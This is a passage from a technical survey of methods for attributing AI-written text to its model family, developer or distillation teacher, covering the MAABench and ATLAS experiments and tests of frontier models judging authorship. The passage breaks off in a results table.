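The Gemma pair may also be two siblings of very different sizes rather than a teacher and its student. *Gemma 2* (2024), by Google DeepMind's Gemma Team, describes training the 2B and 9B models by distillation and mentions the 27B as the 9B's teacher, but it does not name the 2B's. Formatting accounts for much of the difference between them, since removing it after cutting the ends lowered accuracy from 77.1% to 68.1%.

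A student model can be easy to tell from its teacher and still resemble the teacher more than it resembles any other candidate. Ko and colleagues found that when the student is not among the candidates, an attribution system may name the teacher instead.

### Small changes add up

The closest relatives in the study are copies of one model with different amounts of extra training. Modarres and colleagues took Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B and used LoRA to fine-tune each on 1,200 mathematics problems, either from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, or from the harder MATH collection. LoRA keeps the learned change ΔW separate from the original weights W₀, so the researchers could apply as much of it as they liked:

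W = W₀ + α ΔW

They generated answers with α at 0, 0.05, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. They then tried to tell each adapted copy from the original model and from the copy one step weaker. These are the average scores for two of the feature groups, over all the strengths and both sets of problems:

| Features | Llama: copy and original | Llama: neighbouring copies | Qwen: copy and original | Qwen: neighbouring copies |
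|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout | 59.3% | 52.5% | 68.4% | 56.6% |
| Words and characters | 60.2% | 51.5% | 70.5% | 56.5% |

The copies became easier to tell from the original as α increased. Accuracy at telling neighbouring copies apart stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing for Llama and was only slightly higher for Qwen. This is expected, because the KL divergence between two close copies grows roughly with the square of the difference in their weights. The step from α = 0.8 to α = 1 is a fifth of the full change, so each token carries about one twenty-fifth as much evidence as it does between the original and the fully adapted copy.

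The prompts were the same 799 general ones, so training on mathematics had altered how the models wrote about other things. Surprisingly, training on 1,200 worked problems could change a model's wording at least as much as a nearly ninefold difference in size. Using only words and characters, the classifier separated Qwen3 8B from its adapted copies 70.5% of the time on average, but from Qwen3 14B only 57.8% of the time. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 60.2% for its copies and 59.0% for the 70B model.

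The two models reacted quite differently to the same fine-tuning, and the study covers only mathematics. Fine-tuning on fiction or customer service dialogues might have a stronger or weaker effect. Companies also run their models on different software, which might leave its own traces in the text. The experiment rules this out as an alternative explanation for differences between models, because the researchers kept the generation settings fixed and changed only the weights.

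### Lineage as a guide to likeness

Models can be related by shared weights or by a shared developer, and shared weights are a poor guide to how a model writes. The Minitron 4B is a cut-down Llama 3.1 8B, and the adapted Qwen is the original Qwen with a small addition. Both were easier to tell from their originals than some separately trained models from the same developer were from each other.

A shared developer is a better sign that two models will be hard to tell apart. The hardest pairs were models that one company had trained at the same time and in much the same way. When the training process changed, as it apparently did between the two versions of Mistral Small, models with the same name and size became almost as distinct as unrelated models.

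A family label is most reliable when the developer has kept its methods stable and nobody else has retrained the model. Open models are the most exposed to retraining by others, because anyone can fine-tune a copy of Llama or Qwen and publish it under the family's name. The copy still belongs to the family by descent, even if retraining has changed its style.

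## Recognising a family from versions not seen in training, October 2026

Modarres and colleagues' classifier could tell two versions of Mistral Small apart 94.4% of the time. If a developer can change a model's style that much within months, a system that learned the family from the older version may fail to recognise the newer one. Every attribution system faces this problem, because nobody can collect training text from a model that doesn't exist yet. Ko and colleagues, who call this problem version shift, measured in October 2026 how far a family's style persists from one version to the next. They built a benchmark for the problem, MAABench, and an attribution method, ATLAS.

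### Four versions of five families

Ko and colleagues trained their systems on the oldest of four versions from each family and kept the three later ones for testing.

| Family | Training version | Later versions, used only for testing |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | GPT-5 | GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-terra |
| Claude | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Opus 5 |
| Gemini | 2.5 Flash | 3 Flash, 3.5 Flash, 3.6 Flash |
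| Mistral | Small 24B (January 2025) | Small 3.1, Small 3.2, Small (March 2026) |
| Llama | 3 (70B) | 3.1 (70B), 3.3 (70B), 4 Scout |

The training texts are news articles, encyclopedia entries, research abstracts and product reviews. Patent abstracts and forum questions appear only in the tests. For each text, the researchers took details from a human original, such as a headline or a product's name and star rating, and gave the same details to every model. They asked for 90 to 220 words of continuous prose with invented names and figures. For patent abstracts and forum questions, they also changed the instructions, telling the model to write as a patent specialist or a member of an online forum.

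The instructions ruled out headings, lists, and introductory and closing remarks. This removed the formatting and stock phrases that made chat models easy to recognise in other experiments, so a system had to rely mainly on wording and content. It had about 30,000 training texts per family to learn from.

### An adapter for each family

A conventional classifier learns to predict the label directly, and it can use any feature that happens to separate the training texts. In MAABench, for example, Mistral's texts average 162 words and Claude's 199, so length helps distinguish them until Mistral releases a model that writes longer texts. ATLAS instead learns to predict the text itself. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) had found, on images and text, that classifiers built this way consistently did better than conventional ones when the test data differed from the training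 data. The suggested reason is that a system that must model the whole input can't rely on a single clue.

ATLAS starts from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model whose weights *W* stay frozen. For each family *k*, training adds a small LoRA adapter:

W_k = W + B_k A

All families share the matrix A, but each family *k* has its own B_k and its own learned vector, which precedes the text. Together, these contain about 25 million trainable parameters, or 0.33% of the model.

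During training, ATLAS processes a Claude text with the Claude adapter switched on and adjusts the adapter to make each next token more probable. It trains the GPT adapter on GPT texts in the same way, and so on for the other families. This produces five versions of Qwen, each imitating one family's writing. To attribute a new text, ATLAS computes the probability of every token under all five adapters and compares the results.

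ATLAS needs only samples of each family's text, whereas the training-free test described earlier needs the prompt and the candidates' own probabilities. ATLAS therefore works for closed models. However, each adapter represents its family only through an approximation of the oldest version.

### Limiting the influence of a single token

The obvious way to choose a family is to average the log-probabilities of the tokens under each adapter and pick the highest average. But one very unusual token can then outweigh many ordinary ones. ATLAS avoids this by giving each family a score between 0 and 1 on every token:

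r(k, t) = ∏ min(p_k(yₜ) / p_j(yₜ), 1)^(1/T), over every family j other than k

Here p_k(yₜ) is the probability of token *t* under family *k*'s adapter, given the text before it. If no other adapter gives the token a higher probability, family *k* scores 1, however large its lead. Otherwise its score falls towards 0. The temperature T softens this drop. ATLAS averages the scores over all the tokens and over T = 1, 2, 4 and 8, then picks the family with the highest average.

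Suppose a text contains the words "local officials told Marlowe", and that each word is one token. With only two candidates and invented probabilities, the scores at T = 1 are:

| Token | Probability under Claude adapter | Probability under GPT adapter | Claude's score | GPT's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| local | 6% | 2% | 1 | 0.33 |
| officials | 30% | 10% | 1 | 0.33 |
| told | 15% | 5% | 1 | 0.33 |
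| Marlowe | 0.01% | 1% | 0.01 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.75 | 0.50 |

Three tokens each favour Claude by 3 to 1, or 27 to 1 together. The surname favours GPT by 100 to 1. Plain averaging of the log-probabilities therefore picks GPT, by about 3.7 to 1. Capped scoring picks Claude, because the surname can lower Claude's score by no more than one token's share of the average.

Higher temperatures bring the method closer to plain averaging, and at T = 8 GPT is again narrowly ahead, 0.90 to 0.89. Claude is still ahead on the average over all four temperatures, 0.81 to 0.73.

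Capping the ratios discards information. If the adapters reproduced the true sources exactly, multiplying the full ratios would be the best possible test. But the Claude adapter learned from Opus 4.6, and Opus 5 may use different surnames. An extreme ratio is then more likely to reflect something the adapter hasn't learned than to be strong evidence about the family.

### New versions cost more than new subjects

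Ko and colleagues compared ATLAS with nine other methods. Four of these, including Sun and colleagues' classifier, train an encoder, a network that turns text into an embedding. Ko's team used the same encoder for all four, with about as many parameters as the model behind ATLAS, so the comparison mostly reflects the methods. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Test texts | ATLAS | Best rival |
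|---|---|---|
| Familiar versions and domains | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| New domains | 98.0% | 95.3% |
| New versions | 84.3% | 72.0% |
| New versions and new domains | 74.3% | 65.3% |

Five methods score above 99% on versions seen in training, so testing on those versions can no longer separate good methods from mediocre ones. Such tests are also a poor guide to accuracy a year later. The best rival method gets one in 240 texts wrong when they come from versions it was trained on, and more than one in four when they come from those versions' successors.

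For ATLAS, new versions caused nearly eight times as many errors as new domains. Together, the two changes lowered accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. Moving to patents and forum questions lowered accuracy by less than two points when the version had been seen in training, but by ten points when it hadn't. Perhaps a new version shares only some of its predecessor's traits, and fewer of those appear in an unfamiliar kind of text.

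The score of 84.3% is still 80% after correction for chance, so much of a family's style survives from one version to another. ATLAS, trained on Mistral's January 2025 model, recognised at least 76% of the texts from the later Mistral versions. These included Small 3.2, even though Modarres and colleagues could easily tell it from the January model. A new release can differ clearly from its predecessor and still resemble it more than it resembles any other candidate. The ban on formatting and closing remarks may have helped, if those were among the things Mistral had changed.

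### Where the improvement comes from

The researchers trained simpler variants of ATLAS on 10,000 texts per family to find out which parts mattered. The best rival trained on the same number of texts is included for comparison.

| Method | New versions | New versions and domains |
|---|---|---|
| Best rival | 68.8% | 63.8% |
| One adapter for all families, separate starting vectors, plain averaging | 76.1% | 66.1% |
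| Separate adapters, plain averaging | 78.2% | 67.0% |
| Separate adapters, capped scoring | 82.8% | 72.1% |

On new versions, about two-thirds of ATLAS's lead over the best rival comes from modelling the text and a third from the cap. When the domain changes as well, the cap contributes more than half. On versions seen in training, the three variants of ATLAS are within 0.7 points of one another. That fits the reasoning behind the cap, which should help only where the adapters approximate the source poorly.

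ATLAS also needs little training text. With 1,000 texts per family, it correctly identified the family of 80.1% of the texts from new versions, and the full 30,000 raised this only to 84.4%. None of the four encoder methods reached 73% with any amount of data. More text from GPT-5 helps a system recognise GPT-5, but it can't show what OpenAI will change in the next version.

Replacing ATLAS's 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model with a 0.5-billion-parameter one lowered accuracy on new versions from 82.8% to 78.3%, which is still well above the accuracy of competing methods. Someone with modest hardware could therefore run a version of ATLAS, although it has to process each text once per family.

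### Newer Gemini texts that look like Claude's

The errors varied widely between families. In one training run, ATLAS attributed 32.5% of the texts from newer Gemini versions to Claude, and 13.7% of those from newer GPT versions. When the texts also came from a new domain, these figures rose to 52.5% and 24.2%. ATLAS correctly attributed more than 92% of Claude's texts throughout.

Claude's precision is poor, although its high recall makes it look like the most stable family on these figures. All five families supply the same number of texts, so at most 68% of ATLAS's "Claude" verdicts on new versions are right, and at most 57% when the domain is also new. These limits assume that ATLAS recognised every Claude text and made no errors beyond those just listed. An investigator who relied on a "Claude" verdict for a new version in a new domain would accuse the wrong developer at least two times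 in five.

The age of the training models may be part of the explanation. Opus 4.6, the newest of the five, dates from early 2026, while Llama 3 dates from 2024. If all developers' models are changing in similar ways, a recent Gemini text could resemble text from the newest training model more than text from an old Gemini. Claude also had less time to change between its first and last versions than the other families did.

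ATLAS and OTBDetector, one of the encoder methods, both became less accurate as the versions got further from the one used in training. ATLAS was more accurate on every version except the newest GPT, where the two were within 1.5 points. A system trained on GPT-5 would probably do even worse on versions after GPT-5.6.

### The style of a generation

Linguistic evidence also suggests that models from different developers change together. In *Beyond "AI Language"*, Rudnicka and Juzek (2026) compared texts by six models, mostly from 2024, with texts by six mostly newer models given the same prompts. They counted the 150 most frequent words in 10,000-word samples on health misinformation, then used principal component analysis to find the directions along which the samples differed most.

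The main direction accounted for 37.6% of the variation and closely followed the models' age. All six models in the 2024 group were on one side, and five of the six in the newer group were on the other. The exception was Mistral Nemo, which Mistral had released in mid-2024. GPT-3.5 was at one extreme and GPT-5.4 Mini at the other. The older models used words such as "individuals" and "significant" more often, while the newer ones used more of "because", "real" and "not".

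Only some writing habits persist across versions of a model family. GPT models rarely used contractions such as "don't" in either period, but Claude Haiku's rate rose from about 2,600 per million words to 30,600 in Haiku 4.5. A system that had learned the old rate would therefore do badly at recognising Haiku 4.5's text.

Rudnicka and Juzek did not test attribution, and their word analysis covers a single topic. Only a few families appear in both groups, so the analysis can't show whether a model's age or its family generally matters more. But it makes it less surprising that ATLAS confused newer Gemini texts with Claude's.

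If models from different providers came to write in the same style, attribution would suffer more than detection. *SurfacePrint* (2026) trained detectors to separate human posts from one model's output by typographic habits alone. A detector trained on GPT-4o mini did fairly well on every later flagship model, with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.97, but poorly on models from before 2024. (AUROC is the probability that a detector ranks a random machine text above a random human one.) The paper reports signs that providers have converged on "a shared surface dialect", which would help detectors trained on older models recognise newer ones but remove the differences that attribution relies on.

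In MAABench, too, the newer texts remained easy to recognise as machine-written even where their family was unclear. Used for detection, ATLAS had an AUROC that rounded to 100% on new versions and was 99.75% when the domain also changed.

### Deciding when to retrain

Regular retraining is a remedy, but it takes effort, and some releases make it more necessary than others. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) studied a similar problem in detection, using scientific abstracts rewritten by 23 model versions from three vendors. It suggests comparing the vocabulary of a new version's rewrites with that of earlier versions. A large difference would be an early warning that a detector needs updating.

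The same check could work for attribution. A developer would run each new release on a fixed set of prompts and retrain the classifier if the wording differed greatly from that of earlier versions in the family. Since ATLAS did well with 1,000 texts per family, collecting enough new examples should be easy. The older examples would remain useful because the web still contains text from earlier versions. MAABench doesn't measure how much accuracy retraining would restore, because no system in it trains on more than one version of a family.

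### Essays, larger models and mixed authorship

Ko and colleagues also tested ATLAS on an older benchmark, *OpenTuringBench* (La Cava and Tagarelli, 2025). La Cava and Tagarelli had seven open models write news articles from headlines, then varied the conditions. The models were Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5, Mistral, Phi-3, NeuralChat and SOLAR, with 3.8 to 10.7 billion parameters. The attribution systems trained only on news. Random guessing among the seven labels would be right about 14% of the time.

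| Test texts | ATLAS | Best rival |
|---|---|---|
| News, as in training | 99.8% | 99.9% |
| Higher sampling temperature | 89.7% | 84.4% |
| Larger versions of Llama and Qwen | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| Each model's rewriting of its own articles | 98.8% | 96.0% |
| Human text that a model revised or continued | 41.9% | 32.4% |
| Essays | 95.7% | 62.2% |

The essays produced the largest gap. La Cava and Tagarelli's best detector scored an F1 of only 51% on them. The rivals lost about four points on new domains in MAABench but nearly 38 on these essays, probably because MAABench's training data covers four kinds of text and OpenTuringBench's covers one. The finding that versions matter more than subjects comes only from MAABench, because OpenTuringBench doesn't test later versions of a family. The finding may not hold for a system trained on one kind of text, since all four encoder methods lost more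 accuracy on these essays than on the new versions in MAABench.

Changing a model's size hardly affected ATLAS's accuracy, which fell by only 0.1 points when the test replaced the small Llama and Qwen models with versions of about 70 billion parameters. Even if every error had been on those two models, ATLAS would have recognised about 99% of their texts. The larger Llama evidently writes far more like the smaller Llama than like any of the other six candidates, which agrees with the difficulty Modarres and colleagues had in telling the 8B and 70B models apart. The result also suggests that a model's family can be easier to recognise after a change of size than after a change of version, though the size and version results come from different benchmarks.

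In La Cava and Tagarelli's original tests, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 cut their detector's F1 from 98% to 84%, a clearer effect of sampling settings than Sun and colleagues found. MAABench fixes the temperature at 0.7, so its scores may overestimate performance on text generated at higher temperatures.

Text that a person and a model produced together remains very hard to attribute. ATLAS's score of 41.9% is about 32% after correction for chance. Much of such a text is the human author's words, which carry no information about the model. Modarres and colleagues found the same difficulty when they asked models to rewrite a passage.

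### Text from outside the list

ATLAS can only choose among five families, so it mislabels any text from another developer. This is hard to notice because the score depends only on the ratios between the adapters' probabilities. If all five adapters give a token the same tiny probability, all five score 1. A high score therefore means that a family fits the text better than the other four, though it may still fit badly.

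When Ko and colleagues later applied ATLAS to distilled and commercially deployed models, they added a check that rejects a text if no adapter predicts it better than unmodified Qwen does. The MAABench scores don't include this check.

Even with book-length text, it can be difficult to get a system to decline to answer when the text comes from a model it was not trained on. In *Who Wrote the Book?*, Shetty, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected machine-written books averaging 49,000 words from ten models. They trained each system on books from nine models, tested it on books from the tenth, and allowed it to decline when its confidence was low. A method that counts word sequences scored 96% on books by familiar models but 28% on books by the missing model, where declining was the correct answer. The best method scored 58% on the missing model's books.

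In some of those failures, the systems still identified the right family. Shetty and colleagues found that systems often mistook a model not seen in training for another in the same family, for example by labelling a GPT-4.1 book as GPT-5.1. When the researchers counted such answers as correct, three of the trained classifiers scored higher.

A system that can decline to name a family has to treat two kinds of unfamiliar text differently. It should attribute text from a new Gemini version to Gemini and reject text from an unlisted developer's model. If the new version differs enough from earlier ones, both texts may look equally unlike the training data. A stricter threshold would then reject more text from unlisted developers' models, but also more from new versions of listed families.

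## Frontier models asked to name the developer, product line and exact model, late 2026

ATLAS can name only the families on its list, and it needs training text from each of them. The strongest chat models can attempt attribution without a list or examples, because they have already learned from the machine-written text on the web. In December 2026, Desai and colleagues published an experiment in which they gave such models a single text and asked which model wrote it. The best of them, Claude Fable 5.2, named the right developer for 99.8% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but it named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts from models released in 2026.

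### Thirty-four writers and five judges

The texts came from 34 models by 11 developers. The oldest model, Qwen2.5 72B, dates from September 2024 and the newest, MiniMax M3.1 Flash, from October 2026. Each model wrote 25 stories, 25 news articles and 25 op-eds at its default settings. The story prompts came from an existing collection of AI-written fiction. For the news articles, each model received only the topic and length of 25 real articles from October 2026. The op-eds followed short briefs on questions of public debate. A few refusals left 2,542 texts, with a median length of about 2,000 words for stories, 870 for news and 1,000 for op-eds.

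The judges were five models: Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, Google's Gemini 4 Argon and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash. They all received the same prompt and had to name the developer, model family and specific version, with a confidence between 0 and 1. Before answering, they had to list the features that pointed to a particular model, quote an example of each, weigh the features and name the decisive ones. They had no web access or other tools, no writing samples and no list of candidates.

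### Three levels of answer

The product-line scores below are the ones that Desai and colleagues call "family". For Google, the developer level covers both Gemini and Gemma.

| Judge | Developer | Product line | Exact model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 59.9% | 41.0% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 49.7% | 31.6% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 44.8% | 27.9% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 22.6% | 7.9% | 0.1% |
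| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 11.1% | 3.1% | 0.0% |

Without a candidate list there is no fixed chance level, but giving the same answer every time provides a rough baseline. Always answering "Google" would have been correct for 15% of the texts, a higher share than DeepSeek's judge got right. Always naming the same exact model would have been correct for about 3%.

The coarser answers were more accurate mainly because many wrong answers still named a model from the right developer. When Fable 5.2 named the wrong model, it still named the right developer 55% of the time. If its errors had been spread evenly over the other 33 models, it would have named the right developer about 9% of the time.

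GPT-6.1 Sol's low score is surprising, because it was among the best models in the same study at deciding whether a person or an AI had written a text. Recognising AI writing evidently doesn't require knowing how the models differ. Sol named OpenAI as the developer of 71% of the texts, and DeepSeek's judge named OpenAI or Anthropic for 99%.

### What a product line reveals about size

The middle score, for naming the product line, is very weak evidence of how well the judges recognise size. Developers sell lines such as Haiku and Opus as cheaper and more capable versions of one product, but Anthropic doesn't publish parameter counts, so a correct answer of "Opus" identifies a price tier and only probably a range of sizes. A judge could also recognise Opus by some habit from its post-training that has nothing to do with size.

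The choice of models is also a problem. The test included two versions of Opus, one of Fable and one of Sonnet, but no Haiku. A judge that recognised Claude and always answered "Opus" would have named the right line for half of the Claude texts.

What counts as a product line also varies by developer. Moonshot's four models in the test were all called Kimi, so the developer nearly determined the line. Google's Gemma is a separate series of open models in several sizes. When Fable 5.2 named the right developer, it also named the right line about 68% of the time, but easy cases like Kimi may account for some of that. A proper test of identifying size would use small and large models that one developer released together, and score size separately.

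### Three developers are easy to recognise

The overall scores for developers are averages of very high and very low ones.

| Developer | Models | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Argon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 4 | 100% | 97.7% | 100% |
| Google | 5 | 100% | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| Anthropic | 4 | 99.3% | 95.7% | 98.7% |
| Mistral | 1 | 91.8% | 64.4% | 72.6% |
| Moonshot | 4 | 57.0% | 20.7% | 7.0% |
| Alibaba | 5 | 51.5% | 37.1% | 23.5% |
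| DeepSeek | 2 | 40.7% | 34.0% | 15.3% |
| Cohere | 1 | 21.3% | 13.3% | 4.0% |
| Zhipu | 4 | 10.5% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 1 | 5.3% | 1.3% | 0% |
| MiniMax | 3 | 2.3% | 0% | 0.5% |

Fable 5.2 was right for 35.1% of the texts from the eight developers other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Desai and colleagues suggest that the judges were trained on less text from these developers' models, and that some of these models were trained on text from Claude or GPT and write like them.

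The judges had no advantage on texts from their own developers. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse on Anthropic's texts than on OpenAI's or Google's, and Argon did slightly worse on Google's. DeepSeek's judge recognised none of the DeepSeek texts.

Scores for the three big developers were also high when the model was newer than the judge. Opus 5.5 came out a week before GPT-6.1 Sol and three weeks before Gemini 4 Argon, but it named the right developer for 94.7% of Sol's texts and 98.7% of Argon's. ATLAS mistook about a third of the texts from newer Gemini versions for Claude's. This difference doesn't prove that the judges are better than ATLAS, because MAABench's texts are much shorter and its prompts ban formatting and closing remarks.

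The researchers checked for differences between developers without using a judge. For each model they measured how often it used the 150 most common words, along with 16 features of its punctuation, sentences and formatting. They put each feature on a common scale and calculated the distance between models A and B as

d(A, B) = (1/166) Σ |z_A,i − z_B,i|

where z_A,i is the average value of feature *i* in A's texts. For stories, news and op-eds alike, every Claude, GPT and Gemini model was closest to another model from its own developer. These are averages over many texts, so they don't show that one text is enough, but they do confirm that each developer's models share a style.

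Changing the language made little difference. Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98.2% of op-eds by the three big developers' models in seven other languages, including Hindi, Japanese and Polish, compared with 99.1% in English. The classifiers that Modarres and colleagues tested across languages did far worse, presumably because each had been trained on only one language.

The experiment provides much less evidence about short or edited texts. Only 29 of the 973 texts from the three big developers had fewer than 500 words, and the judges saw every text unedited.

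### A "Claude" verdict is less certain than it looks

Fable 5.2 had near-perfect recall for Claude and GPT but low precision. It named Anthropic for 587 texts and was right for 51% of them, and it named OpenAI for 776 and was right for 39%. Nearly all of the errors were texts from the other eight developers. When it named one of those eight, it was right 79% of the time.

Its precision would probably be higher on most websites, because the eight developers supplied 62% of the texts in the experiment, likely far more than their share of machine-written text online. If Claude wrote 30% of the machine-written text on a site, these developers wrote 10%, and Fable 5.2 again mistook about 18% of their texts for Claude's, about 94% of its "Claude" verdicts would be right.

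### Why the exact name is usually an older one

Whether the judges could name a model depended largely on its age. These are Fable 5.2's results, with the middle figure inferred from its overall score.

| Release date of the writing model | Models | Texts | Exact model correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 to March 2025 | 3 | 225 | 64% |
| July to December 2025 | 7 | 525 | about 24% |
| 2026 | 24 | 1,792 | 0.06% (one text) |

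Opus 5.5 correctly named the model behind about half of the texts from the three oldest models and none of the texts from the 2026 models. When the judges failed, they usually named an older model from the same developer.

The simplest explanation is that a judge can't give a name it has never encountered. Opus 5.5 could recognise OpenAI's style in a text by GPT-6.1 Sol, but it was trained before that model existed.

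However, this doesn't explain all the failures. Fable 5.2's training data run to June 2026, and eight of the 2026 models came out between January and April, yet it named the exact model for at most one of their roughly 600 texts. It did name the right developer for every text by three of the eight, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemma 4 (31B). Training data that only mention a model are probably not enough for a judge to recognize its writing. The data also need to include texts published under the model's name, which take months to accumulate.

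A low score for exact models is therefore weak evidence that the texts lack the necessary clues. Classifiers trained on examples can find such clues, as Sun and colleagues showed for models from different developers and Modarres and colleagues showed for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But some models in the same family, such as the two sizes of Llama 3.1, are hard to tell apart, so knowing more about the models would not fix every error.

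Fable 5.2's results on the three oldest models suggest that knowledge of a model matters a lot. It named the right developer for about 156 of their 225 texts and the right exact model for about 144, so when it got the developer right, it usually got the model right too. This may overstate its skill, because if it tends to answer "Gemma 3 27B" whenever a text looks like Gemma's, it will be right about such texts by Gemma 3 27B even if it can't distinguish that model from Gemma 4.

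Giving the judges labelled samples from each new model would separate the two explanations. If the judges still failed, the texts would be the problem. A plain list of names might also help. In the study's parallel test on human peer reviewers, such a list raised Fable 5.2's accuracy from 55% to 76%.

The judges' stated confidence was a poor guide to whether they had named the exact model correctly. Argon was at least 85% confident for nine in ten of the texts from the three big developers. It named only about 180 exact models correctly in the whole experiment, so at most about a fifth of those confident answers were right. Fable 5.2 was more cautious, usually giving a confidence of 30% to 50%. Argon's confidence was a better guide to the developer, which it named correctly 89.5% of the time when it was 75% to 85% confident and every time when it was at least 95% confident.

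### The habits that judges cite

The judges' explanations for the three big developers are largely consistent. To compare them, Desai and colleagues split the explanations into separate observations and used Opus 5.5 to group those that described the same habit. The table shows habits that appeared much more often in Opus 5.5's or Argon's explanations for one developer than for any other, counting only texts that the judge attributed correctly.

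| Developer | Stories | News articles | Op-eds | Punctuation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Aphorisms, clipped dialogue, one-line paragraphs | Hedged claims, open admission of gaps in the evidence | Aphorisms, balanced contrasts | Curly quotation marks, no comma before the last item in a list |
| Anthropic | Recurring motifs, quiet endings | Balanced tone, polished lines for quoted speakers | Accurate real-world detail, fair treatment of opponents | Spaces around dashes |
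| Google | Stacked adjectives, clusters of sensory detail | Invented people with stock names, dramatic adjectives | Clichés, intensifiers | A mixture of curly and straight quotation marks |

Brzozowski and Chung (2026) independently found that language models reuse stock names for invented experts. Each model family has its own cast, whose names appear together far more often than chance would predict. Claude's includes Elena Vasquez, Marcus Chen and Amara Okafor, while Gemini's includes Aris Thorne. Claude therefore uses stock names too, although the table might suggest that only Gemini does. The particular names can still be a clue to the family.

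Some of these habits would be easy to lose, since many websites convert quotation marks and dashes automatically and an editor would probably remove invented people from a news article. In one explanation, Fable 5.2 attributed a story to Gemini 3 Flash mainly because of its mixed apostrophes and stray spaces. The explanation included the caveats that the style alone "could fit several models" and that the version was "a best guess".

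### Whether the stated reasons caused the answer

A language model can give a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The best evidence comes from the same study's test of whether a person or an AI had written a text, which used the same format for explanations. Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a text must be human because it contained a date earlier than the first chatbots. The researchers took 190 texts that mentioned a year, changed every year to 2026 and ran the judges again. Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Carbon each changed at most four verdicts on who had written the prose, and at most four on who had supplied the ideas. That was no more than they changed when the researchers repeated the test on the original texts. The date therefore rarely decided these judges' answers, even when the explanation relied on it.

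The dates evidently did influence DeepSeek's judge. After the change, it switched 29 of its verdicts on ideas from human to AI, compared with eight when the researchers repeated the test unchanged.

Asking a model to reason before it answers can also affect the answer. When the prompt asked GPT-6.1 Sol for structured reasoning before its verdict, its accuracy at recognising human ideas in AI-written prose rose from 84.2% to 94.8%. Its accuracy at identifying who wrote the prose in the same texts barely changed, from 74.9% to 73.7%. Attribution to a developer depends heavily on prose, so structured reasoning may matter less for that task.

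The judges Opus 5.5 and Argon both recognised more than 95% of Claude's texts, but they tended to cite different writing habits as evidence. A text contains many overlapping clues, so both explanations could be accurate but incomplete.

Other explanations are uninformative. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek's judge cited supposed GPT habits more often when judging other developers' texts than when judging GPT's own. Even the three better judges usually cited few of the habits that distinguish Claude when they wrongly attributed an open-weight model's text to it, probably because they had defaulted to a familiar name.

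A reader can use the quotations in an explanation to check that a habit is present in the text, but not that it determined the answer. Testing this for attribution would require changing one habit at a time, as the researchers did with the years. For example, converting every quotation mark in Gemini's texts to the same style would show whether the judges still recognised the texts.

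## When one developer's model has learned from another's

A family label works only if a developer's models write more like each other than like other developers' models. Distillation can undo this, because a model trained on Claude's answers may write like Claude. In Desai and colleagues' experiment, the three best judges each named Claude as the author of at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 and by Zhipu's GLM-5.3.

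Such errors point to a teacher only if distillation caused them, and the clearest evidence of whether it did comes from models whose teachers are known.

### Six students with declared teachers

Ko and colleagues tested six openly downloadable models whose publishers say they distilled them from GPT, Claude or Gemini. They trained a new version of ATLAS on only these three families, and had each of the six models write 1,997 short texts from MAABench prompts.

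For this test they replaced the capped scores with a simpler measure. They calculated how much family *k*'s adapter raised the average log-probability of a text, s_k, above the value under unmodified Qwen, s₀. They then compared this gain with the gains of texts from unrelated families:

z_k = [(s_k − s₀) − μ_k] / σ_k

Here μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of the gain over 3,994 texts by Mistral and Llama models. The score compares a text's gain with theirs because an adapter might make any chatbot's prose more probable. If Mistral and Llama texts gain an average of 0.10 from the Claude adapter, with a standard deviation of 0.05, a text that gains 0.25 scores 3. ATLAS picks the family with the highest score.

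| Base model of the student | Declared teacher | Named GPT | Named Claude | Named Gemini | No adapter beat plain Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | GPT-5.2 | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-5 | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | Claude Opus 4.6 | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Opus | 23.0% | 76.4% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.4% | 10.6% | 76.0% | 0.6% |
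| Qwen3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |

ATLAS gave the right teacher the largest share for all six students, which random guessing would achieve about once in 729 attempts. The most convincing pair is the two students built on Qwen3-8B, because ATLAS assigned one to GPT and the other to Gemini, matching what their publishers had declared. The two GPT students started from different base models, Qwen and Llama, but ATLAS traced both to GPT, so style followed the teacher more than the base model.

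The conditions were favourable, however. Four of the six students learned from the same model versions that Ko and colleagues used to train the adapters (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and, twice, Gemini 2.5 Flash). Since ATLAS is less accurate on later versions of a family, it would probably trace a student of Claude Opus 5 less reliably. The results also omit the base models before distillation, so they don't show how much distillation changed each student.

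The method works much better on a model than on a single text. ATLAS named the wrong teacher for 6% to 37% of texts, depending on the student, and it takes many texts to be confident about which family has the largest share.

### Recent models without a declared teacher

Ko and colleagues then applied the same test to recent models from other developers, without assuming that any of them had learned from GPT, Claude or Gemini.

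| Model | Developer | Closest to GPT | Closest to Claude | Closest to Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% |
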